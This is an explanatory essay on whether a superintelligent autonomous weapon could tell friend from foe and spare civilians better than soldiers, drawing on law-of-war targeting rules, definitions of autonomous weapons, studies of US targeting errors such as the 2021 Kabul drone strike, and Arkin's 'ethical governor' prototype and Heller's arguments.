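# Could a superintelligent machine tell friend from foe and spare civilians better than humans?

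## What would such a machine have to do, and what counts as better than humans?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, and government experts have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss limits on them. Part of the case for such weapons is humanitarian. Soldiers have a poor record of sparing civilians, and fear and anger drive many atrocities, so a machine that feels neither might kill fewer innocent people. In written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark calls this argument "intuitively appealing" but raises several objections. Governments also use the argument. At a UN meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons under the law of war and opposed any new restriction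 on them, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The most ambitious form of the argument concerns a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. No such machine existed in December 2026. Enemark set aside even a machine with general human-level ability as "highly speculative" and wrote about narrower software that takes over one function of a weapon at a time. The definition covers only thinking, so a superintelligent machine would not necessarily have better cameras than a soldier, fuller information or kinder aims.

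### Friend, foe and everyone else

Telling friend from foe involves two separate tasks. The first is recognising one's own side, and mistakes here lead to friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The second is working out who on the opposing side is a lawful target. A machine could be excellent at the first task and hopeless at the second.

Armed forces recognise their own side largely through radios and secret codes. Military aircraft carry a transponder for "identification friend or foe". A radar station or missile battery sends a coded radio query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft checks it and transmits a coded reply. Modern military versions encrypt the exchange and change the keys regularly, so an enemy who records a reply cannot play it back later. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

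The lack of a valid reply is much weaker evidence. An aircraft that gives none may be hostile, but it may also be friendly, with a broken transponder, an expired key, or a pilot who has switched the device off to avoid detection. It may belong to a neutral country, or it may be an airliner, since civil transponders answer only in open codes, which anyone can imitate. The device therefore sorts aircraft into "friend" and "unknown", not "friend" and "foe" as its name suggests. Better electronics would not change this, because the method can only recognise parties that cooperate by sharing a secret in advance, which an enemy does not do.

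The same holds on the ground. If an army gave all its soldiers perfect beacons, friendly fire from mistaken identity would nearly vanish. But the army's weapons still couldn't distinguish an enemy rifleman from a farmer, because neither carries a beacon.

### Whom the law allows soldiers to attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, does not use the category "foe". Its main text on targeting is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, though it accepts the basic targeting rules as customary law.

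Under the protocol, a combatant is a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, other than medical staff and chaplains. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants at almost any time, including those who are asleep or retreating. Everybody else is a civilian and not a lawful target. Civilians include clerks in the enemy's tax office and workers in a munitions factory, although the factory itself is a lawful target. If soldiers are unsure whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires them to presume so.

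Two further categories depend on what a person is doing at the time. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection while doing so. In 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for the law of war, proposed three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. A villager who buries a bomb under a road meets all three conditions, but a baker who sells bread to the troops does not. Combatants gain protection when they are in enemy hands, clearly show that they want to surrender, or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

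A man can be a civilian at breakfast, a lawful target at noon while he lays a mine, and a civilian again by evening. A soldier can stop being a lawful target in the second it takes to drop a rifle and raise both hands. Uniforms help identify ordinary combatants, but they don't help with the man laying the mine, and they are misleading when a soldier surrenders, because he is still wearing his. In civil wars, where related but less extensive rules apply, many fighters wear no uniform.

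This is why recognising objects is only part of the job. Enemark points out that sensing something with the size and shape of a rifle is different from judging who is carrying it and why. In a region where herders carry guns to protect against thieves, a camera that never misidentified a stick as a gun would still not settle whether the person holding the gun was a lawful target. The machine would need to infer a person's role and intention from their behaviour, and to notice when either changed.

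### Three rules for every attack

The protocol then sets rules for the attack itself.

- Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, never on civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire at an enemy tank on a bridge but not at the bus behind it.
- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. A commander may not bring down an inhabited block of flats to kill one sniper on the roof.
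- Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take, before and during an attack, to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. A drone crew that finds an ammunition lorry parked beside a market holds fire until the market has closed, if the lorry is likely to stay.

It is disputed whether proportionality can be turned into a calculation. The rule compares two unlike things, expected civilian harm and expected military advantage, and both are forecasts. The law judges attackers on what they could reasonably expect at the time, so an attack based on a mistake can still be lawful. A lawful attack can also kill civilians without any mistake. If a strike on a headquarters kills three civilians in the street outside, and the commander had foreseen about that number and reasonably judged it not excessive, the strike did not break the rule.

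So "it would obey the law better" and "it would kill fewer civilians" are separate claims, and a machine that never broke a rule might still kill many people.

The duties fall on people in any case. The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), would apply all three rules to these weapons. It places the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Saying that a machine "complies with the law" therefore means that people can use it without breaking the law.

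### Weapons that choose and software that advises

The machine's share of this work depends on the kind of system. The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under this policy, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and could override it. The ICRC's definition is similar. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), its report of an expert meeting, defines these weapons by their autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

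Neither definition requires intelligence. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) notes that the American definition covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and even landmines. The paper adds that, if read literally, the definition could cover a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda.

British doctrine of 2017 defined autonomy far more strictly. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which means grasping what a commander wants to achieve and working out how to achieve it. The same doctrine stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This was easy to promise because hardly any existing system would have met the definition. Lundgren and Wood suspect that Britain chose the definition so that it could make this promise. A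 British document of 2022 replaced it with a looser definition that is still narrower than the American one.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that Enemark describes, shows the gap between the two approaches. Once launched, it circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes. It needs no link to an operator. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under the British one of 2017, because it does not understand why anyone would want the radar destroyed. Enemark adds that it apparently cannot call off its attack if people come near the radar. It only recognises radar signals and makes none of the judgements about people that the law requires.

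In September 2026 the UN expert group agreed on its own description. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This is much closer to the American definition than to the old British one. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 128 countries backed the text. The description is not part of any treaty, and a review conference in November 2026 failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

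A targeting support system, by contrast, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides whether to attack. It might mark forty buildings on a map as probable command posts and leave an officer to approve or reject each one. The boundary is harder to find in practice. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that governments should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), they reason that software which merges sensor data, assigns targets and sequences the firing of hundreds of platforms already functionally selects and engages targets, whatever the individual drone does. Sari sees a similar difficulty in the UN wording. In a network,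 the sensor that finds a target, the program that checks it and the launcher that fires may differ from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly which parts make up "the weapon".

Under the 2025 draft, a weapon could count as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets beforehand. A person who approves each target at the end of the process may also have too little time or information to judge it, which is the problem behind the disputed standard of meaningful human control.

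These differences limit what the evidence can prove. A superintelligent weapon would be autonomous by every definition, including the British one. The weapons and software that armies have used fall well short of the British standard, and much of the software only supports targeting. We can therefore learn little from the successes or failures of a radar-seeking drone about how a far more capable machine would treat a surrendering soldier.

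### Three measures of "better"

Suppose that such a machine existed and that somebody wanted to test the promise. There are at least three things to count.

One measure is the error rate, the share of decisions to attack or hold fire that turn out wrong. Engineers usually use this measure, but it treats all errors alike, so a mistaken strike on a van with one driver counts the same as one on a shelter with two hundred people inside. The rate also depends on the proportion of civilians in view. If 990 of every 1,000 people in view are civilians, a system that never flags anyone is right 99 per cent of the time but has no military use.

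Another measure is civilian deaths per attack. This comes closer to what people care about, and it includes the deaths that lawful attacks cause. But an army can lower the figure by adding attacks that kill no civilians. If it kills 50 civilians in 100 attacks, the figure is 0.5. If it then adds 400 strikes on equipment in empty desert, the figure falls to 0.1, although the death toll is still 50.

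The last measure is total civilian deaths in the war, which is roughly the number of attacks multiplied by the civilian deaths per attack. A machine can reduce the deaths per attack but also increase the number of attacks by making them quick and easy. The invented numbers below compare a year of war in which human staff choose the targets with a year in which a machine does.

| | Human staff | Machine |
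|---|---|---|
| Decisions to attack or hold fire | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 400 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Attacks | 400 | 8,000 |
| Civilian deaths per attack | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Civilian deaths in the year | 200 | 800 |

The machine's error rate and civilian deaths per attack are both one-fifth of the human staff's, but four times as many civilians die because the machine is used for far more attacks. The human staff's slowness had limited the number of attacks. With these figures, the machine causes as many civilian deaths as the human staff if it is used for 2,000 attacks a year, and it saves lives only if its commanders order fewer.

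But if the machine's 8,000 attacks end the war within the year, while the human staff would have fought on at the same pace for five years, the war causes 800 deaths instead of 1,000. The number of deaths in the whole war is the measure that matters most to civilians, but it is also the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with a war that did not happen. Enemark notes that even if AI reduced unjust harm in individual incidents, it might raise the overall risk of political violence, for instance by speeding up attack and defence until conflicts escalated beyond anyone's grasp. The total would then also have to include deaths in wars that would not otherwise have begun.

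All of these measures also compare the machine with a human, and the choice of human can decide the result. Enemark objects that advocates use the record of human frailty as their benchmark and ignore the potential for human improvement. By that logic, a worse machine would become acceptable if soldiers' conduct got worse. The comparison could also be with soldiers who use other technology. Some participants at the ICRC's 2014 meeting argued that remotely operated weapons under direct human control could offer many of the same advantages. A machine might easily outperform a frightened conscript who has two seconds to decide in the dark, but it would be harder to outperform a rested crew that watches the same drone video from a safe distance and has an hour to decide.

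## Why do people attack the wrong targets, and how often?

A machine would not have to be perfect to do better than soldiers. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Larry Lewis (2018) asks only whether it would pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier does. Lewis is an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, and has spent years studying how American forces came to kill civilians. He was answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that machines must be perfect because we can expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis replies that soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen did not meet that expectation.

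To apply Lewis's standard, we need to know how often soldiers kill civilians. We also need to know why, since sharper senses would prevent only some of these deaths.

### Four causes of civilian deaths

- Misidentification means taking a civilian, a civilian object or a friendly force for a lawful enemy target. A sniper sees a farmer with a hoe and shoots him as a gunman.
- Attackers may hit the target they intended without noticing that civilians are there, such as a family in the cellar below an enemy position.
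- Attackers may foresee that civilians will die and accept it, because they judge that the military gain is worth it. The proportionality rule governs these decisions.
- In a deliberate attack, the attackers know that the people in front of them are civilians and kill them anyway.

Better perception would help most with the civilians nobody noticed, but it has limits even there. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study that covers American targeting errors, has a separate heading for civilians who enter the target area after the weapon is on its way. Better perception would also prevent misidentification when the difference is visible, such as that between a hoe and a rifle, but it would help less when the difference is in what someone intends to do.

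A perfect recognition system would do little about civilian deaths that commanders foresee and accept, beyond making their forecasts more accurate. It would do nothing to prevent deliberate attacks on civilians, and an army that wanted to kill them could use the system to find them.

Military analysts usually distinguish misidentification from "collateral damage", which means harm to civilians near a lawful target, whether or not anyone foresaw it. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) sorts several thousand incidents into three types of collateral damage and two of misidentification. One incident can have several causes. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* examines more than 2,000 incidents from twenty years of operations and identifies twelve "pathways" to harm. Each incident involved at least one of them.

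### Half of which casualties?

The best-known figure on human error in targeting comes from Lewis's CNA report *Redefining Human Control* (2018), which found that misidentification caused "about half of all U.S.-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan". That made it as common a cause as collateral damage, which people often assume is the main one.

In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for JCOA, the US military's lessons-learned office, Lewis called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He cited the Department of Defense's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which he had worked on. A small team had visited Afghanistan for that study with the support of the American commanders there. The Department blacked out most of the casualty statistics before releasing the study, so outsiders cannot use that version to check the share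 of casualties caused by misidentification.

The one-half figure is a share of people, not incidents, and it covers only people harmed by American forces. The 2010 study defines a "casualty" as a local non-combatant killed or wounded by combat operations. Lewis gave no dates for the figure, but the military had reliable counts only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, so we can probably learn little from it about the early years.

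*Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, overstates the 2018 report's finding when it cites the report for the claim that human misidentification caused nearly half of *all* civilian casualties during the war. Insurgents caused more than 80 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, according to *Recounting the Dead*, a study of the harm done by the NATO-led coalition. Everyone else, including American forces, therefore caused less than 20 per cent. Misidentification accounted for nearly half of the American share, so a machine that prevented every American misidentification would have prevented less than a tenth of all civilian casualties.

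Many of the mistakes began with soldiers who felt threatened. In May 2011 an American observation post in Kunar province had come under attack every day for a week. The soldiers saw figures digging and moving rocks on a ridge near a position the enemy had fired from before. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack. The figures were girls aged 6 to 17 who were cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles. They had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.

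Soldiers made the same kind of error at checkpoints and in convoys. They would signal to a driver to stop, then fire warning shots, then shoot at the car or the driver. The 2010 study looked at 43 such incidents from January to May of that year. In only four had the people concerned shown clear hostile intent from the outset, for instance by throwing rocks. Thirty-four of the other 39 incidents caused civilian casualties. In one case, soldiers who wanted to cross a road signalled to the traffic to stop, and ended up shooting when one vehicle kept going. According to the study, they could have let the vehicle pass and then crossed. A better camera would not have helped much, because the soldiers did not need to identify anything about the car.

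The words soldiers used also caused trouble. The study warns against "leading language", which gives a commander listening over the radio a conclusion instead of what the soldier saw. Examples include calling every man of a certain age a "military-age male", which makes him sound like a fighter, and describing anyone who digs by a road as a bomber.

But the human record could improve. In July 2009 the new coalition commander, General Stanley McChrystal, issued guidance on the use of force. It differed little from his predecessors' guidance, but he kept pressing his officers to follow it, and the 2010 study attributes much of the later improvement to that persistence. Air attacks caused about 50 per cent fewer civilian casualties in the first half of 2010 than a year earlier, although the coalition had more troops and was fighting more. Lewis found no apparent harm to the mission. He attributes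 much of the progress to planning that left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure, such as studying an area's normal daily life beforehand. Over the same period, civilian casualties from checkpoints and ground fire rose, and the total caused by the coalition stayed roughly level.

Local knowledge seems to have helped too. Per operation, incidents that harmed civilians were about three times as common when coalition troops worked alone as when Afghan forces accompanied them. The researchers caution that the joint operations may have been easier, but soldiers told them that Afghan colleagues could tell who belonged in a village.

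This bears on Enemark's complaint that advocates of autonomous weapons ignore the potential for human improvement. At least in air attacks, the coalition was a harder standard for machines to beat in 2010 than in 2008, even though its people had not become more intelligent.

### Three mistaken attacks

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The ship's crew had about seven minutes to identify the aircraft. One operator reported a transponder code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Others called out that it was descending and speeding up. It did not answer radio warnings, though many were on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The captain fired two missiles, and all 290 people on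 board died.

The ship's computer had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. Once people in the control room believed the aircraft was an F-14, they interpreted later readings to fit that belief. This is sometimes called scenario fulfilment. Trabucco and Heller report that the roboticist Ronald Arkin lists machines' freedom from it among his reasons for trusting them.

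In Kabul in August 2021, the Americans had far more time. A suicide bomber had just killed at least 170 Afghans and 13 American service members at the airport, and intelligence suggested that the next attack might involve a sedan. Drones began to follow a white Toyota Corolla, a common car in the city. According to TIME, analysts watched it for hours through high-resolution cameras, saw men load it with large bundles and believed the bundles were explosives. On 29 August an officer authorised a missile strike on the car.

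The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The supposed explosives were water containers, which Ahmadi and a colleague had filled because his neighbourhood was short of water, according to Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the attack "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after two American newspapers investigated, according to Human Rights Watch's *When Targeted Killings Become Tragic Mistakes* (2021). Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the Air Force's inquiry, said the military had never tracked the Corolla it was looking for, The Intercept (2021) reported.

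Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The August 29 Drone Strike in Kabul* (2021) attributes the error largely to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Hours of watching reinforced the first guess instead of correcting it, because an aid worker's errands look like a bomber's preparations to someone who is watching from the air and expects a bomber.

The drone's narrow view was a second cause of the strike. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) points out that the children were outside the video frame. A wider view might have stopped the attack even if the analysts had still believed Ahmadi was a threat.

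Said called the Kabul strike unique and blamed the short time and the high threat, which Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* found hard to accept. Just Security's *Hidden Negligence* describes the strike as characteristic of two decades of American practice. An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 supports this second view. A drone crew followed vehicles for about three and a half hours because they had been heading towards American special forces. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up some 12 kilometres away. Before the attack, analysts elsewhere who were studying the same video reported that children were present, but their message reached the drone crew and not the troops who had to decide on the attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, and stopped only when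 the pilots saw people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. His men had been fighting for twenty hours, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their powerful scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. Although all his sources of information had agreed, his men fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

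Agreement of this kind can be much weaker evidence than it seems. If three sources are each wrong one time in ten and err independently, all three will be wrong together once in a thousand cases. If the same false expectation misleads them all, that rises to once in ten. Men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are likely to see an enemy when something moves. Ramos thinks software that merged the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he wants a person to make the decision.

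Expectations can even lead people to dismiss a correct suspicion. Near Basra in 2003, two American pilots noticed something orange on a column of vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel that marks friendly forces. Their controller told them no friendly forces were nearby. They decided they were looking at rockets, the kind of target they expected, and attacked. The column was British, and one soldier died. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in that phase of the war. Lewis notes that the US military found friendly fire easier to reduce than civilian casualties, partly because friendly units can tell each other where they are.

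Stress, tiredness and haste make these errors more likely. According to Trabucco and Heller's review of the psychological research, lack of sleep slows reactions and weakens attention, time pressure overloads people with information, and the threat of harm narrows what they perceive and leads them to act without checking the consequences. One experiment they cite found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. The crew of the Vincennes had seven minutes to decide during a battle, and Ramos's men had gone most of a day without rest.

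The analysts who watched Kabul were under pressure to prevent another massacre, but nobody was shooting at them. Their mistake suggests that taking people out of danger, or replacing them with machines that don't fear death, removes only some of the causes of mistaken attacks, because even a calm observer can have the wrong idea of what it is looking for.

### Soldiers' attitudes to civilians

Not all harm to civilians comes from mistaken identity. In 2006 the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 17 per cent in each group agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Roughly one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property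 when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to say this as those with low levels. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

The survey shows that some of these men did not accept the distinction between civilians and combatants that they were supposed to apply. Telling such a soldier more reliably who is a civilian would not make him care. The survey does not show how many civilians these men killed, and a man who agrees with a harsh statement on a form may behave well on patrol. The reluctance to report also means that official records probably miss some of the worst cases.

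### Civilians at the intended target

Two American attacks in Yemen in April 2025 killed more civilians than all the mistaken attacks in Afghanistan and Iraq described above. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense has admitted 80 civilian deaths at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre. "Accepts" in the title means that the department admits the deaths, not that planners expected them and went ahead.

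At the port, however, there is good reason to think the planners expected some deaths. The US military announced at the time that it had attacked Ras Isa to cut off fuel and revenue to the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, so it hit its intended target. Most of the dead worked there, and workers are likely to be present at an operating port. The death toll alone does not show whether the planners expected anything like 80 deaths. Airwars' director called the strike a "monumental mistake", while Human Rights Watch called the attacks on the port an apparent war crime.

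The Department admitted 153 civilian deaths in Yemen in 2025, including five in an attack on a house in the capital. More than half of the 153 died in the attack on the port of Ras Isa. If the planners foresaw deaths on that scale, they accepted more civilian deaths there than the official record lists for the rest of the campaign, errors included. A machine that could recognise every object in the port would have confirmed that it was the right port. It could have saved the workers only by forecasting the death toll more accurately, and only if that forecast had changed somebody's mind.

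The detention centre is harder to classify. If the planners mistook it for a barracks, the 68 deaths there count as misidentification, and better information might have prevented them.

### What the counts leave out

Every figure so far depends on somebody having counted, and often nobody did. The Yemen report covers three incidents, while Airwars documented at least 30 in the same seven-week campaign, with at least 224 civilians killed. The Department's report for 2025 also recognises no civilian harm from its declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria, and omits its attacks on boats it said were smuggling drugs. Yet the United States is one of the few countries whose military publishes such figures.

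The 2010 study describes its data on Afghanistan as ranging from robust to non-existent. The coalition's tracking office had only a handful of staff, who relied on units' reports and could not verify them. Air attacks were especially hard to check afterwards. Reports differ even on well-documented incidents. For Uruzgan, the 2010 study lists 23 civilians killed and 12 wounded, while Lewis's 2018 report gives 23 "civilian casualties".

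The gaps are unlikely to be random. When soldiers kill a civilian they mistook for an enemy and nobody investigates, the death may be recorded as a successful attack on an enemy. The Kabul strike would probably have looked like a success if reporters had not traced Ahmadi's movements that day. Official figures may therefore undercount misidentifications.

Lewis has recommended that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people by mistake. They would need to know how many decisions humans made as well as how many were errors, and the total number of decisions is missing. Researchers for the 2010 study heard of many occasions when soldiers held their fire, often at greater risk to themselves, and no civilian was harmed. These occasions seldom appeared in official reports because the rules generally required units to report only bad news.

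## What is the case that a machine could choose targets and force better?

Advocates of autonomous weapons start from the record of human error. The best known is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The US Army helped fund his work on the subject. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that robots can behave better than soldiers in war, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. He thinks even an imperfect improvement would be worth pursuing because it would save civilians.

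### Arkin's reasons

Arkin's best reason is probably that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching car carries a bomb may die if he waits to find out. A robot can wait, because losing it costs only money. Many of the people soldiers shot at Afghan checkpoints might have survived if the soldiers had been able to wait.

A robot guarding only itself could wait for stronger evidence before shooting than a soldier could, because losing it matters less than losing a person. Suppose that a soldier alone at a checkpoint values an innocent driver's life as much as his own. If he holds fire, he dies if the driver is a bomber, and if he shoots, he kills an innocent person if the driver isn't. Shooting therefore does less expected harm once the chance of a bomb exceeds 50 per cent. If a robot takes his place, and its loss counts as a hundredth of a life,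 the threshold rises to 99 per cent. But if ten soldiers are asleep within range of the bomb, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent whether a soldier or a robot is on guard, so the robot's advantage disappears when it is protecting people. A robot that a person controls from a distance would have the same advantage as one that makes its own decisions.

Arkin also argues that designers can leave fear, anger and frustration out of robots. He cites the Iraq survey described earlier, in which soldiers and Marines who had lost a member of their team reported more ethical violations. He adds that robots "need not" suffer from the scenario fulfilment that misled the crew of the Vincennes. The cautious wording is right, because a program that gives too much weight to its first guess would repeat the crew's mistake even without stress.

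Robots could also have more information. Arkin expects them to carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and to combine many sources faster than a person could. If one such system had made the decision in Uruzgan, nobody would have had to relay the analysts' report of children.

His last reason is that robots working alongside soldiers could watch for crimes and report them, and that their presence alone might prevent some. This could be valuable because soldiers are reluctant to report their comrades, but the robots would not need weapons to do it.

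Arkin lists several "daunting problems" that were still unsolved, including building software that can tell fighters from civilians better than people do, turning treaties into rules a machine can use, and clearly assigning responsibility. He thought it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

### The ethical governor

In 2009, Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype of one part of such a robot. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and it works in four steps.

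1. **Identification.** The robot's perception software labels each possible target, for instance as a combatant, and gives a degree of certainty. People set a threshold before the mission. If the certainty is below it, the robot may not attack, but it can move to get a better view.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the situation with a list of forbidden attacks, written as logical formulas. One formula forbids attacking an identified target that is close to a cultural landmark. A single match blocks the attack. The prohibitions that come from the law of war stay in force from one mission to the next, and changing them requires a special two-key permission.
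3. **Obligation.** At least one rule must positively require the attack, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys in a certain zone. Otherwise the robot holds fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
4. **Force.** The governor takes the most effective weapon on board and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards those that break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the least. If that harm is still too great, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, there is no attack.

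To decide what is "too great", the prototype uses a table that rates the military necessity of destroying each target from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. Arkin's team made up these limits for the demonstration.

In one of the team's examples, a drone finds a small enemy convoy inside its permitted zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone has identified the convoy with confidence, no prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the mission's rules require attacks on convoys. The governor therefore moves on to choosing what force to use.

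The drone carries four missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In the team's invented data, a bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and a missile 20 per cent, so the governor tries a bomb first. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, because that is prohibited, and those that would damage the flats, because that is too much harm for a convoy rated at level 2. It then finds a position that spares both buildings. The bomb may still kill anyone in the taxi, but level 2 allows a little collateral damage, so the governor permits the attack.

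This search can miss the least harmful attack because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops as soon as one passes. In this example, it stops before reaching the missiles. They might well have spared the taxi, since in the team's data a missile endangers civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. If each of the four missiles had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, together they would have had a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. Someone has to judge whether that is better than a 90 per cent chance that puts the taxi at risk, and in the prototype the programmers had already done so when they chose the order of the search.

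Arkin's team tested the governor only in a computer simulation. In another scenario, the simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In both scenarios the drone had already identified the enemy correctly, which the team acknowledged was a major assumption of the research. The tests therefore showed that software can apply written rules to a correct description of a scene.

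The same rules give little protection when the description of the target is wrong. Given what the analysts believed about Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul, the governor would probably have approved the strike. It would have treated the car as an identified bomber and assigned a high level of necessity because of the threat to the airport, and it would not have counted the children outside the video frame.

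### Heller and the idealised soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, disputes many critics' view that machines could never identify people reliably enough because only a human can understand another human's intentions. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that the law depends much less on intentions than these critics assume, and that soldiers are bad at reading them anyway.

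A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and surrender also depends on outward signs. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher whom Lewis was answering, argues that the signs of surrender vary so much between places and armies that recognising it means recognising an intention. Heller replies that the law protects only those who express the intention clearly, and that there are few recognised ways to do so. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands or wave a white flag, aircrews waggle their wings, and ships stop firing and lower their flag.

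Heller makes a similar argument about civilians who join the fighting. The ICRC's test concerns the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind. A civilian who fires at troops or carries ammunition to the front line is a lawful target whatever his motives.

A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe. A machine wouldn't have to read his mind, because the legal test is what he is doing, not what he feels. But the task is still hard, because a camera overhead may be unable to see what he has put in the hole.

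Heller accepts that some cases require an understanding of people, and discusses one that Human Rights Watch devised. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting at them to stop. Human Rights Watch argues that a person would understand the scene, while a machine might see two armed people and a third running at it. Heller replies that if the guns are recognisably toys, the machine only has to recognise an object. If the mother shouts "put your toys down", it only has to understand her words, and it may understand her language when the soldier does not. But if the guns look real and her words are unclear, Heller concedes that a human would be better at seeing that the children are playing.

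Heller then makes the soldier more realistic. He is a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die, and there is fighting all around him. The boys are fifteen. This soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire before thinking. Heller's main complaint is that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions, when no such soldier exists.

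Feigned surrender is another of Heller's examples. He argues that soldiers usually cannot tell a false white flag from a real one, which is the same failing critics expect of a machine. If soldiers could tell, fighters would have given up the trick long ago, because it requires them to expose themselves to attack. A machine might even do better than soldiers, because it could risk waiting until the fighter reached for his weapon.

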